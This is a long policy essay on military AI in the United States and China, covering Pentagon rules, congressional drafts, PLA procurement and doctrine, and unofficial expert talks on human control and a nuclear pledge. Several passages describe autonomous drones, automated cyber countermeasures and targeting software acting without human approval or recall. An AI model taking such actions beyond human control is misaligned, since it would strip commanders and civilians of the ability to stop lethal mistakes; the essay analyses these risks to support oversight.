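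American forces also mistakenly struck a girls' school in the first days of the war. They had labelled it a military facility, reportedly because their data was out of date. The allegation that AI chose the target has not been established, and an old record could have misled a human analyst just as easily. The strike still shows why human approval is not enough, because an officer who relies on the same faulty record as the software will probably approve the same mistake, and faster targeting leaves less time to catch it.

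These reports all concern software that advises people, not weapons that choose their own targets, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover most of that software. A stricter rule on autonomous weapons would therefore have done little to prevent the strike on the school, while checking the age of the data might have done more.

### Have the safeguards given way to speed?

Critics think the government is removing restraints. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the American privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of claiming to support constitutional rights without acting to protect them. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions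 to kill would make it easier to go to war.

A US official told NOTUS that the military ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09. But the directive sets out how the Pentagon can approve weapons that attack without a human in the loop, and does not require one. The official may have been describing what American forces do in practice, which could be stricter than the directive, but practice can change without public notice.

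The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on Trump's memorandum emphasises that commanders remain accountable at every level. The matching passage in the memorandum is mainly about free speech, surveillance and privacy. Commanders are already responsible for their attacks under the law of war, so this passage adds little on autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon's best argument is about its adversaries. Bondar and Mande believe Russia has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone, and that Russia learns from every battle while Washington deliberates. They want American forces to experiment now, in their own exercises, and to study how the systems fail. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, also thinks US policy must take account of what adversaries will bring to a battle. This fear of falling behind makes restraint difficult between rivals, but it doesn't prevent a country from testing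 its weapons.

Horowitz, who worked for Biden, is not especially worried about a new version of the directive, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust is reasonable only if the military finds out which weapons are unreliable. Trump's memorandum ordered standard testing methods for national security AI and called for a test range. But the strongest evidence for the critics is that the Pentagon is cutting its independent testers while asking for a vast increase in drone spending, since testing needs to grow with the number of weapons.

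### What Congress may change

Congress could make the safeguards harder to undo. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence authorization act. The draft would put the directive's review process and its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also make that standard more specific:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control.
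- The system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.
- The Pentagon must collect data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- No AI may make the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records could also help in a crisis with China, because an officer trying to explain an accident would have evidence of what the software had done.

Most of this text follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, contributed through two other bills. The committee used substantial parts of one, on autonomous weapons and military AI, which he worked on with Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The other, with the Republican senator Tom Cotton, would make the Pentagon assess how AI affects its troops' essential skills. This addresses a weakness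 in every promise of human control, because an officer who can no longer judge a target without software is unlikely to notice when the software is wrong.

The Senate draft would not slow the military's adoption of AI much. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, and it leaves out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The House version would give the Pentagon even more freedom. The department would have to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but it could decide most of the details itself.

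Negotiators were still working on the final act in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, expected them to settle it at the same time as the defence spending bill, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. The compromise could still leave out the Senate's rules. If it does, Reed may get another chance, because Democrats take control of both houses in January and he is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Trump could still veto the final act.

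## What the Chinese military has done

Outsiders know much less about the PLA than about the Pentagon, whose rules Congress can read and debate. They rely on military theory, journal articles, procurement notices, parades and the judgments of foreign governments. These sources show fairly clearly what the PLA wants from AI, but less clearly what AI its units already have. They show even less about what a Chinese officer must check before a drone fires.

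### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese strategists describe modernizing their forces as three overlapping processes. Mechanization gives the PLA better machines, informatization connects them through networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI. *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*, an article on the Japanese business site 東洋経済オンライン, traces the first official use of "intelligentized warfare" to a 2019 defence white paper. In 2020, the Party's leaders told the armed forces to pursue all three together.

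Beijing has never officially defined the term. A common definition comes from Li Minghai, a senior colonel at China's National Defence University. He describes a war in which intelligent weapons, and tactics designed for them, operate on land, at sea, in the air, in space, across radio and computer networks, and in people's minds. His definition covers almost any war between modern armies and does not specify how much a machine may decide.

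The PLA wants AI to speed up command because of how it plans to win wars. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that the Pentagon believes China's main theory of war is probably "system destruction", which means paralysing an enemy by hitting its sensors, communications and command posts. AI would help the PLA find these weak points and guide precise strikes against them. Speed matters because ships move and radars switch off, so a target that takes an hour to find may be gone by the time a missile arrives.

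Both militaries describe this contest with a model from the American air force colonel John Boyd. Each side observes, works out what is happening, decides, acts and then starts again. The faster side leaves its enemy reacting to a situation that has already changed. AI can greatly shorten the first two steps, which leaves the human decision as the slowest part. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania found Chinese military thinkers who expected combat to become too fast for people to keep up with.

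Chinese military theorists write about the army they would like to have, and they have good reason to praise intelligentization because Xi Jinping has made it a priority. In July 2026 a contributor to the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, called for intelligentized command and control to suit the new era. In October another contributor opened an article on intelligentization with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology changes how armies fight, often against their commanders' will. Neither article proves that any unit has an intelligentized command and control system.

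### What worries Chinese experts

Chinese specialists have been more open about the technology's faults than the theory would suggest. The best-known evidence is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a study of Chinese defence journals by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group in Washington. Bresnick examined what Chinese experts thought stood in the way of intelligentized warfare. He reviewed more than 50 articles, according to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*.

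Several authors doubted that the PLA could build trustworthy AI, protect its networks or keep its communications working in a major war. CSET's *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks* adds that the PLA struggles to collect and manage military data and to develop advanced sensors, and that the authors considered its technical standards and testing too weak. These problems may be particular to China. Bresnick told Lawfare that Chinese experts fear they are still behind the United States and may be falling further behind, but hope AI will let them leap ahead in the longer run.

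These could all be worries about losing, since even a commander who doesn't care about civilians wants a missile to hit the right ship. But many of the authors also feared civilian deaths, attacks on friendly forces, and wars that AI might start or escalate, according to CSET's summary of the study. Some thought the escalation could become nuclear. An earlier CSET study had found similar fears about strategic stability. So at least some Chinese experts worry about safety in the same sense as Horowitz and Sisson.

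A worry about performance can still lead to safer weapons, though it depends on the worry:

| Worry | Change that would help the PLA fight | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data and weak testing | Better data and more realistic trials | Safer |
| Attacks on friendly forces | Better recognition of targets | Safer |
| Jammed communications | Drones that can act without an operator | More dangerous, because nobody can recall them |
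| Slow decisions | Less time for human checks | More dangerous |
| Civilian deaths | Better recognition, if commanders ask for it | Safer, but it may cost speed |
| Unintended escalation | None that is obvious | Safer only if commanders accept delay |

A military that cared only about winning would deal with the first two worries and probably make the next two changes. The last two are a better test of concern for safety, because acting on them could put the PLA at a disadvantage in battle. Some experts writing in the journals see these dangers, but their articles do not show that commanders have accepted any delay to avoid them.

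Journal authors also have their own interests. An engineer who complains about poor data may be asking for a bigger budget, and Chinese editors are unlikely to print an attack on the policy of intelligentization. Many of the authors wanted the PLA to use AI once the technology became trustworthy.

The PLA's ambitions for AI have continued since Bresnick's study. The American research organisation RAND (2026) analysed more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025, along with public statements by senior officers. It describes AI as central to the PLA's goal of matching or surpassing the American military by mid-century.

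In September 2026 Xie Siqiang of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences raised further doubts in the PLA Daily, the military's own newspaper. He warned that biased data could magnify strategic misjudgments and that runaway autonomous systems could escalate a conflict. He wrote the article for the opening of the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing that many foreign officers attend, so part of its purpose was to reassure them.

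Two later articles look more like advice to Chinese officers. In November a contributor argued that AI had hidden uncertainty in every link of the chain of command rather than removing it (PLA Daily, 2026). This describes the danger of a targeting program well, since it can turn a doubtful radar return into a definite symbol on a screen. On December 3 another contributor wrote that human wisdom was irreplaceable in decisions about war, because people understand complicated situations, make moral judgments and bear the final responsibility. An official newspaper would be unlikely to print this if the leadership objected to it, but officers do not have to obey an opinion article.

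### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement notices are better evidence of what the Chinese military does than journal articles are, because procurement requires the PLA to spend money. CSET has used these notices in two large studies.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which 338 won at least two. State-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still led, taking 11 of the top 15 places. But 1,222 organisations won just one contract, so the PLA was trying many suppliers.

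Probasco and colleagues then examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years. They used keyword searches and an OpenAI language model to find and translate the documents, reviewed a large share by hand, and checked the original Chinese. Most requests had small budgets, and many gave companies only three to six months to deliver, which suggests the PLA was experimenting.

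The PLA mostly sought decision support in many of its requests. Some were for software that would combine images from satellites, drones and ships to track targets. Others sought ways to detect submarines, one of the American navy's main advantages. American officers divide an attack on a target into six steps: finding it, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon and a time, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests concerned the first three steps and a few concerned the last, so the PLA was mainly asking for software to show people where to shoot. American forces say they used AI in the same way against Iran.

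A more ambitious request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. A single operator who gave each aircraft ten seconds of attention would need over 13 minutes to attend to all 80, so the software would have to do much of the flying and coordination itself. It is unclear whether the software would also choose targets.

Two other groups of requests are relevant to the accidents that a hotline is supposed to contain. In the first, the PLA sought network tools that could automatically act against a newly discovered weakness, and a platform for "active cyber defense" that could trace intruders to their source and take aggressive countermeasures. Probasco and colleagues could not be sure that all of these tools used AI. Still, the earlier example of an automated American strike on a Chinese port could also happen in reverse.

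The other group sought to predict political events from news, social media and business data. Probasco and colleagues warn that Washington may have to rethink how it signals to Beijing if Chinese leaders rely on such programs. Software trained on past confrontations could misread a reassuring move, as the Chinese team misread the American carrier in the crisis simulation, and give the wrong reading as a calculated probability.

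The notices have serious limits as evidence. They show what the PLA asked for, but Probasco and colleagues don't know how well any resulting system worked or whether a unit adopted it. The dataset contains no secret documents and no major weapons. The study also left out most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which CSET plans to cover later, so it reveals little about the weapons most likely to operate autonomously. Other researchers can't easily check the study, since the notices are no longer online and CSET withheld references to individual documents because they are sensitive.

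In April 2026, as a congressional committee prepared to discuss new export restrictions, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* used the procurement documents to support limits on China's access to American chips. The researchers' support for these limits helps explain why they emphasise some findings, but it is no reason to distrust the data.

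China displayed some of its military hardware at a parade in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the display included unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets. Such parades are meant to impress foreigners as well as the Chinese public, and observers can't learn from them how a drone's software works or what orders its operators follow.

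In May 2026, *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) described an AI agent that its Chinese developers said could speed up analysis and overcome obstacles "without human intervention". The agent finds targets in satellite data, and a person could still decide whether to attack them. But the developers advertised the lack of human intervention, which suggests that they expected customers to see it as an advantage.

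### DeepSeek and other commercial models

The PLA wants to be the first military to use generative AI in war, or close behind the first, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*. Much of the technology comes from companies that did not design it for war. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, even though many other notices required bidders to have three years in business.

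Chinese military researchers have also used American models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that a group including scientists from the Academy of Military Sciences had adapted Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They had trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but a company cannot practically enforce such terms once a foreign army has copied the model.

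A year later, Reuters looked for similar evidence about DeepSeek and found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned the company's models, and one that mentioned a model from its rival Alibaba. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, had shown a military vehicle that used DeepSeek and could drive itself on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

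The claim may be exaggerated, but it illustrates the problem with human control. An officer checking one scenario a minute would need almost seven days without sleep. In practice, he would check the few that the software ranked highest and trust the software on the rest. The PLA Daily's warning about hidden uncertainty applies here, because a language model can sound as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

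A public dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon is hard to imagine between DeepSeek and the PLA. The PLA can also download an open model and change it without asking anyone, in which case only its own rules would restrain it.

### The rules outsiders can read

The PLA does not appear to have published a rule comparable to Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It may well have one, since it keeps many of its regulations secret. In November 2020, for example, it put trial rules for joint operations into force and described them publicly but did not release the text.

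The publicly available evidence is a series of statements. On March 11, 2026, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin said that people must keep the leading role in military AI and that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. His ministry is closer to the armed forces than the Foreign Ministry is, but his statement was also a convenient way to criticise Washington.

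The table compares the directive with Jiang's statement and China's 2022 diplomatic paper on autonomous weapons:

| Question | Pentagon directive | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Which weapons? | Autonomous and semi-autonomous ones, with listed exceptions | "Relevant" ones |
| What must people do? | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Keep the weapon under human control |
| Who approves a weapon that picks its own targets? | Three senior officials, twice | Not stated |
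| How must testers try it? | In realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts | Not stated |
| Can people stop it? | It must break off or get instructions if it can't finish within set limits | People must be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time |

China's wording is stricter than that of the American directive in the last row, since "human control" sounds stronger than "appropriate" judgment. But neither Chinese text specifies whose approval a PLA engineer needs or which tests a drone must pass.

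China has written detailed rules for civilian AI. After Xi called in July 2026 for AI to remain under human control, the PLA's news site carried a Xinhua commentary listing what China had already done about the risks: an amended cybersecurity law, special rules for generative AI and fake media, and ethical standards. None of these was a military rule, and the commentary did not tell Chinese officers how to keep AI under human control.

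Experts have complained about weak standards and testing. Even if the PLA has a strict secret rule, the rule will not do much good if the PLA lacks the means to test a weapon properly.

### The Party's reasons for keeping control

Even without a published rule, the Communist Party has its own reason to keep people in charge of weapons. A weapon that made its own decisions would weaken the system of Party control over the military, which the Party has spent almost a century building. Its oldest principle of military organisation is Mao Zedong's saying that the Party must command the gun. Political commissars share authority with the commanders of PLA units, and Party committees supervise them both.

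A laboratory experiment suggests that Chinese engineers take this principle seriously. In June 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the National Defence University's Joint Operations College had created an AI commander for computer war games. It stood in for the senior officers who would make the decisions in a real war, because they didn't have time to play in large numbers of simulations. The researchers gave it full authority in the game but confined it to the laboratory. The newspaper explained that China does not let AI lead its armed forces because only the Party may command them.

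State Security Minister Chen Yixin showed a similar concern with political control in September 2026, when he listed six dangers of AI in the official magazine *China Cyberspace*. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes his concerns as mainly political control, technological independence, foreign threats and rivalry between countries. The first danger he listed was hostile forces using AI to spread rumours and undermine the political system. His first remedy was the Party's overall leadership, including its control of the internet and data, according to United Daily News.

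Chen's sixth danger was that AI is fundamentally transforming military struggle. According to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, he wrote that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. He said AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one in the American and Israeli war with Iran. In David Cowhig's translation of the article, Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" of AI policy and security its "baseline requirement".

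For Chen, military AI is dangerous largely because other countries are using it well, and the natural response is to build better AI. He does not command troops or speak for the PLA, but his reasoning shows how a leader can take AI's dangers seriously and still want more of it.

The weakness in the argument from Party control is that the Party wants to prevent disobedience, which is a narrower aim than preventing accidents. A drone that attacks the wrong ship while following its orders exactly has not challenged the Party's authority. The Party might even consider software more loyal than an officer, because software never plots against the leadership and always carries out Beijing's latest instructions.

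### An army that doubts its own officers

The PLA's low opinion of its commanders pushes it towards automation. Chinese military newspapers have for years repeated the "five incapables", a self-criticism that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or handle surprises. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so few of its officers have had to do these things in combat.

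Software that assesses the situation and recommends a plan would help with most items on that list. Probasco and colleagues think such decision-support systems are especially important to the PLA because they could compensate for officers it doesn't trust. That makes human approval a weak safeguard, since an officer whom the army considers unable to judge a situation is poorly placed to overrule the software when its assessment is wrong.

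Bresnick suggests in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making could keep it from getting the full benefit of decision-support systems. A regional commander gains little from getting a recommendation in a minute if he then waits two hours for permission to act on it. The PLA could solve this by trusting its commanders more or by letting software act within limits set in Beijing, and the second would be easier for a leadership that distrusts its officers.

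The two pressures can therefore coexist. The most likely result is a force in which a few people at the top decide whether to fight, while software makes more of the decisions below them. That arrangement would fit both China's acceptance of human control over nuclear weapons and its narrow definition of the autonomous weapons it would ban, but it would do little to prevent a patrol drone from firing on a ship in peacetime. This is only an inference from what the PLA says and buys, and a published rule on conventional weapons could prove it wrong.

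### After the purges

Xi's purges have strengthened both pressures. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and General Liu Zhenli, whom Milley's successor had called in 2023. The PLA Daily accused them of undermining the system that gives the commission's chairman the final say. By October, Xi and Zhang Shengmin were the commission's only remaining members.

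Xi removed his most senior general over a question of authority, so he is unlikely to hand that authority to a machine. The purges therefore support the argument that people will stay in charge at the top of the PLA. But a two-member commission cannot supervise hundreds of weapons programs or approve many urgent requests in a war. If Xi reserves more decisions for himself, his officers will have to wait longer and will be more tempted to let software act in the meantime.

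The purges may also change how officers treat a machine's advice. Suppose a program identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, but a colonel suspects it is an airliner. If he overrules the program and is wrong, he will have to explain why he ignored the army's approved system, whereas if he follows it and it is wrong, he can blame the software. Fear of punishment would add to automation bias. American officers also have careers to protect, but they do not face a purge on this scale.

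The purges could make the PLA's AI more reliable if they make procurement more honest, although nobody intended them as a safety measure. Part of the campaign has targeted corruption in weapons buying, and a corrupt buyer may accept a drone that has failed its tests. In 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department before he became defence minister, for taking and giving bribes. The Pentagon has an interest in presenting China as a growing threat, since it asks Congress for money on that basis, but its December 2025 report on China's military described both a risk and a benefit for the PLA. The Pentagon expected the purges to disrupt the PLA in the short term but thought they might make it more capable later.

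Someone would still have to turn Xi's principle of human control into rules for testing and using weapons. Zhang Shengmin made his career as a political officer, and Zhang Youxia, whom Xi removed, was one of the few senior generals who had fought in a war. The Party is due to choose a new commission at its congress in 2027. If the new members include officers who have run operations or tested weapons, the PLA will at least have leaders who know what those rules need to cover.

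## What unofficial experts from both countries have agreed

The PLA's next leaders could learn about rules for military AI from Chinese scholars who have discussed such rules with Americans since 2019 in the Track 2 dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS. Because the participants cannot bind their governments, the talks are a useful test of whether the two countries' experts disagree about military AI, or whether problems arise only when armed forces have to make concessions.

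### Who takes part and who pays

The idea for the dialogue came from a session on AI at a security conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Brookings then approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, and the two teams held their first round that October. Xiao Qian of CISS gave this account at a public Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). The teams had met 11 times by then and 14 times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS, or about twice a year. They meet in third countries but met online during the pandemic.

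Brookings names two private funders: the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest. But the Chinese team is not wholly independent of its government, because CISS is part of a state university and does research for the Foreign Ministry and other ministries. Its experts are probably less free to criticise Beijing as a result, but they have a better chance of reaching officials.

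Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for part of Biden's term, leads the American team. Other members have included Melanie Sisson of Brookings, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, and Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue and now runs an association of AI companies. The Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, including Xiao, Sun Chenghao and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity specialist.

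It is unclear whether serving officers attend the talks. John Allen, a retired Marine general, was president of Brookings when they began and wrote about them with Fu Ying in 2020. Schneider has served as an Air Force officer. On the Chinese side, Lu thanked a "senior counsel" for help with the war games, according to the webinar's automated transcript. He may have said "senior colonel", a PLA rank, but the transcript is too unreliable to tell. Sun has written that retired officers can contribute to Track 2 talks, but did not say whether any attend these.

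### Memos, dinners and war games

At first, the two teams said little in public about their talks. Meserole said at the webinar that this eased some of the pressure, and that dinners and private conversations built trust. He thought the most useful exercise was an early exchange of memos on how AI systems can fail.

The memos dealt with one argument for cutting corners on safety. Americans who believe that the Chinese don't understand AI's faults may expect China to deploy it recklessly and feel that they must rush too. A competent Chinese memo weakens that belief, but it answers only part of the argument because it doesn't show that PLA commanders share its writers' understanding.

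Schneider's war games began as simple written scenarios. She left out which country had caused the accident, so neither team had to defend its own side. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams and tried to contain the effects of an AI mistake during a conventional war. The two sides took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider learned a good deal from the dangers each chose.

By spring 2024, Brookings was reporting three shared understandings:

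- Weapons that use AI should comply with the laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm.
- They should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control".
- Humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

The first restates law that both countries already accept. In the second, the word "or" lets each side keep its preferred standard. Only the third sets a fairly clear limit, and it is the one the presidents later adopted.

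The teams also found disagreements. The Chinese experts were generally more sceptical that artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or surpasses human thinking) would arrive soon. Lu doubted that current methods could produce it at all, while Xiao said Chinese scientists were fiercely divided. Schneider thought the more important question was when leaders would believe a machine was good enough to make strategic decisions. A leader who believed this too early could hand a decision to a system that was not ready to make it.

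### Two glossaries instead of one

The experts repeatedly found that they used the same words differently. Xiao said they were encouraged by the five recognised nuclear powers, which had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult talks. But the Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote separate glossaries and compared them.

Brookings first published the American half, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, in August 2024. The team added nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. It used government definitions where it could, but none of the entries is official.

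Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in 2023, defended keeping two glossaries. She said the aim was to learn why the two sides defined a term differently, and that a single compromise definition could hide the reasons. She is right that a vague joint text would have been worse, but the separate glossaries also let the experts avoid the hardest step, choosing one definition that both militaries would have to follow.

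### The proposals of September 2026

Two members of the dialogue, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published their recommendations about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents them as an American and a Chinese perspective, so they are not a joint plan. The Straits Times summarises what each proposed:

| Subject | Sisson | Jiang |
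|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | Only humans may start one that uses AI | AI must not attack autonomously |
| Other important targets | The same rule for strategically important infrastructure | Protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare |
| Use of nuclear weapons | None reported | AI must not decide independently |
| Meaning of human control | None reported | A shared definition of "meaningful human control" |
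| Accidents | None reported | A military hotline for AI incidents |

Sisson's and Jiang's rules are closest on nuclear command, but even there the differences in wording could change what is allowed. Suppose an American officer orders an AI agent to break into China's nuclear command network, and the agent chooses which computers to disable. Sisson's rule would allow this because a human started the attack. Jiang's might not, because the agent then attacked by itself. In his earlier reply to Sisson, Kahl suggested a stricter pledge that neither country use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command at all, which would clearly rule out the attack.

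Kahl's version is also the safest. An officer in Beijing who saw the network failing would have the same reason to fear a nuclear strike whether a person or a program had started the attack. Sisson's rule would prevent some accidents, but not a deliberate attack that went further than intended.

Jiang names civilian services as the infrastructure to protect, while Sisson's phrase leaves more room for argument about what is strategically important. Both governments might find Jiang's protections hard to accept if they covered attacks ordered by humans, because a military with access to an adversary's infrastructure may want to keep that access for a war. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of gaining access to US energy, water and transport networks, which Beijing denied.

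Another weakness of rules based on the target is that software can't reliably spare nuclear command or a hospital if it can't identify the computers they depend on. In the earlier example of the Chinese port, the American software did not detect that the servers it shut down carried military radar data. A person asked to approve the strike might not have known about the radar data either.

Jiang's hotline would have the same delays as the existing lines. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times, thinks Beijing may need days to decide how to respond.

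Jiang is a scholar, but he is well connected in this field. His biography in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* lists him as a member of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. In an interview about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he said that current language models were not predictable, stable or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*). Anthropic's chief executive had said much the same.

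### One drone, two definitions

Jiang's request for a shared definition matters because the same weapon can meet one reasonable definition and fail another. An example would be a drone that circles over an area for up to six hours, searching for signals from air-defence radars. When it detects a signal that matches one in its memory, it dives onto the radar without an operator's approval, though an operator can call it off by radio. Israel developed a similar drone, the Harpy, decades ago and sold it to China.

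In the American glossary, meaningful human control requires operators to make an informed, conscious decision and to have enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful. Engineers must also have designed and tested the weapon for effective control, and the operators must be properly trained.

China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons lists conditions for an acceptable weapon, including that people must be able to suspend it at any time. A rival definition could come from that condition.

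| Situation | Informed decision before launch | Power to stop the drone at any time |
|---|---|---|
| The officer knows the area well and the radio works | Complies | Complies |
| The officer knows the area well, but the enemy jams the radio | Complies | Fails |
| The officer knows little about the area, but the radio works | Fails | Complies |

In the first situation, both governments could say that the drone was under meaningful human control, although no person chose the radar it hit. In the second, Washington could still say so, because an informed officer made the decision before launch. In the third, Beijing could say so, because an operator had a working stop button, even if he did not know what was next to the radar. Each government could keep the promise as it understood it and sincerely accuse the other of breaking it.

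Neither definition is official. The Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser than the glossary's, so American forces would find it even easier to meet. The Chinese defence ministry's statement, reported by Xinhua, covers only "relevant" weapon systems, which might not include the drone.

The American definition becomes harder to apply as time passes. Five hours after launch, the officer's original information may be out of date, because a truck-mounted radar could have moved beside a hospital. The glossary does not specify how recent the information must be. The Chinese condition has a different weakness, because an operator who trusts the drone too much may not press the stop button. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) recommends that both governments formally acknowledge this kind of automation bias.

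A good shared definition would require both an informed decision and the power to stop the attack. A drone would then have to break off its attack as soon as it lost its radio link, so an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. This vulnerability probably explains the lack of a shared definition better than any difference in philosophy does.

### What agreement among experts is worth

Participants mainly claim that the dialogue corrects myths about how the other side uses AI and lets experts explore a problem before their governments have settled on a position. The memos and war games make both claims plausible. Xiao thinks the talks achieved their original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts, but she concedes that political tension limited progress and that new sanctions made each round harder.

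These people are judging their own work, and they may not be typical of the officials who write military rules. Organisers tend to invite experts who are willing to listen and likely to come back. An American who thinks every Chinese proposal is a trap, or a Chinese officer who regards safety talk as an American trick, would probably not attend. Kimmel's poll is consistent with this suspicion, because members of unofficial talks were more hopeful than former negotiators about almost every topic.

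The agreements still have some value despite this objection. Kahl knows what the Pentagon might accept because he used to run its policy office. But he served under Biden, and his views may have little influence on Trump's officials. The Chinese experts have closer ties to their government, mostly through civilian ministries.

At the 2025 webinar, a reporter from Breaking Defense asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed. No one answered at first. Schneider then said that none of the speakers "can speak directly for either side's military". She added that Washington had published policies on the subject, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

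The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) was more pessimistic and found no sign that the two governments' positions were converging, despite official and unofficial talks. Sun Chenghao said on the sidelines of a forum in Hong Kong that rules for military AI could provide common ground, but that tension between the two countries made effective cooperation "logically difficult" (Chen and Chen, *Chinese and US experts agree*).

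Qi Haotian of Peking University believes Track 2 talks have had "tangible policy impact", though he gives no example. In the same essay, he says the next step is to overcome bureaucratic barriers and bring the experts' ideas into military decisions. This suggests the ideas have not yet had much effect on the armed forces.

The experts may be most useful when they work out practical details that presidents leave aside. Qi, for instance, lists what each government should report during an AI incident:

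- when it happened and which sector it affected
- how confident investigators are about who caused it
- any signs that someone has faked the evidence
- what they have done to stop it spreading

The official AI incident channel will need a list like this one. Kahl proposes a way to check that a message or voice on a crisis line is genuine, since AI can now imitate both. Officials could adopt either idea without giving up a weapon or defining "meaningful human control".

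### Did the experts produce the nuclear pledge?

The Lima pledge of November 2024 on human control over nuclear weapons is the best evidence that unofficial talks can affect policy. Brookings had reported the same principle as a shared understanding that spring, before the first official AI talks in Geneva. At the webinar two months after Lima, Kahl said the group was proud that the presidents had endorsed the principle. Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the dialogue, seemed to credit the experts' glossary for the pledge.

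Forrest's claim is the weakest, because the glossary came out less than three months before Lima and the sentence in the pledge doesn't depend on any of its definitions. Kahl's claim is more careful. He described an endorsement without saying that the experts had caused it.

Other accounts emphasise government work. CNAS attributes the pledge to "a year of grinding diplomacy". Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he and Chris McGuire were thinking about AI and nuclear weapons while in office. He says many nuclear specialists wondered why they should take on AI when they had so many other problems.

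The Pentagon had already put a broader version of the idea in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, when Kahl ran its policy office. He may therefore have brought the government's position to the unofficial talks, rather than getting the idea from the experts there.

China's change of position is harder to explain, and the experts may have had more influence on it. CISS works for the Foreign Ministry, so Chinese officials could easily have learned that American experts accepted the principle and were not using it as a trap. But Beijing rejected the Seoul text in September 2024, months after the experts had reported their agreement. If the dialogue helped, China still did not agree until Biden had asked Xi directly and the wording had become narrower.

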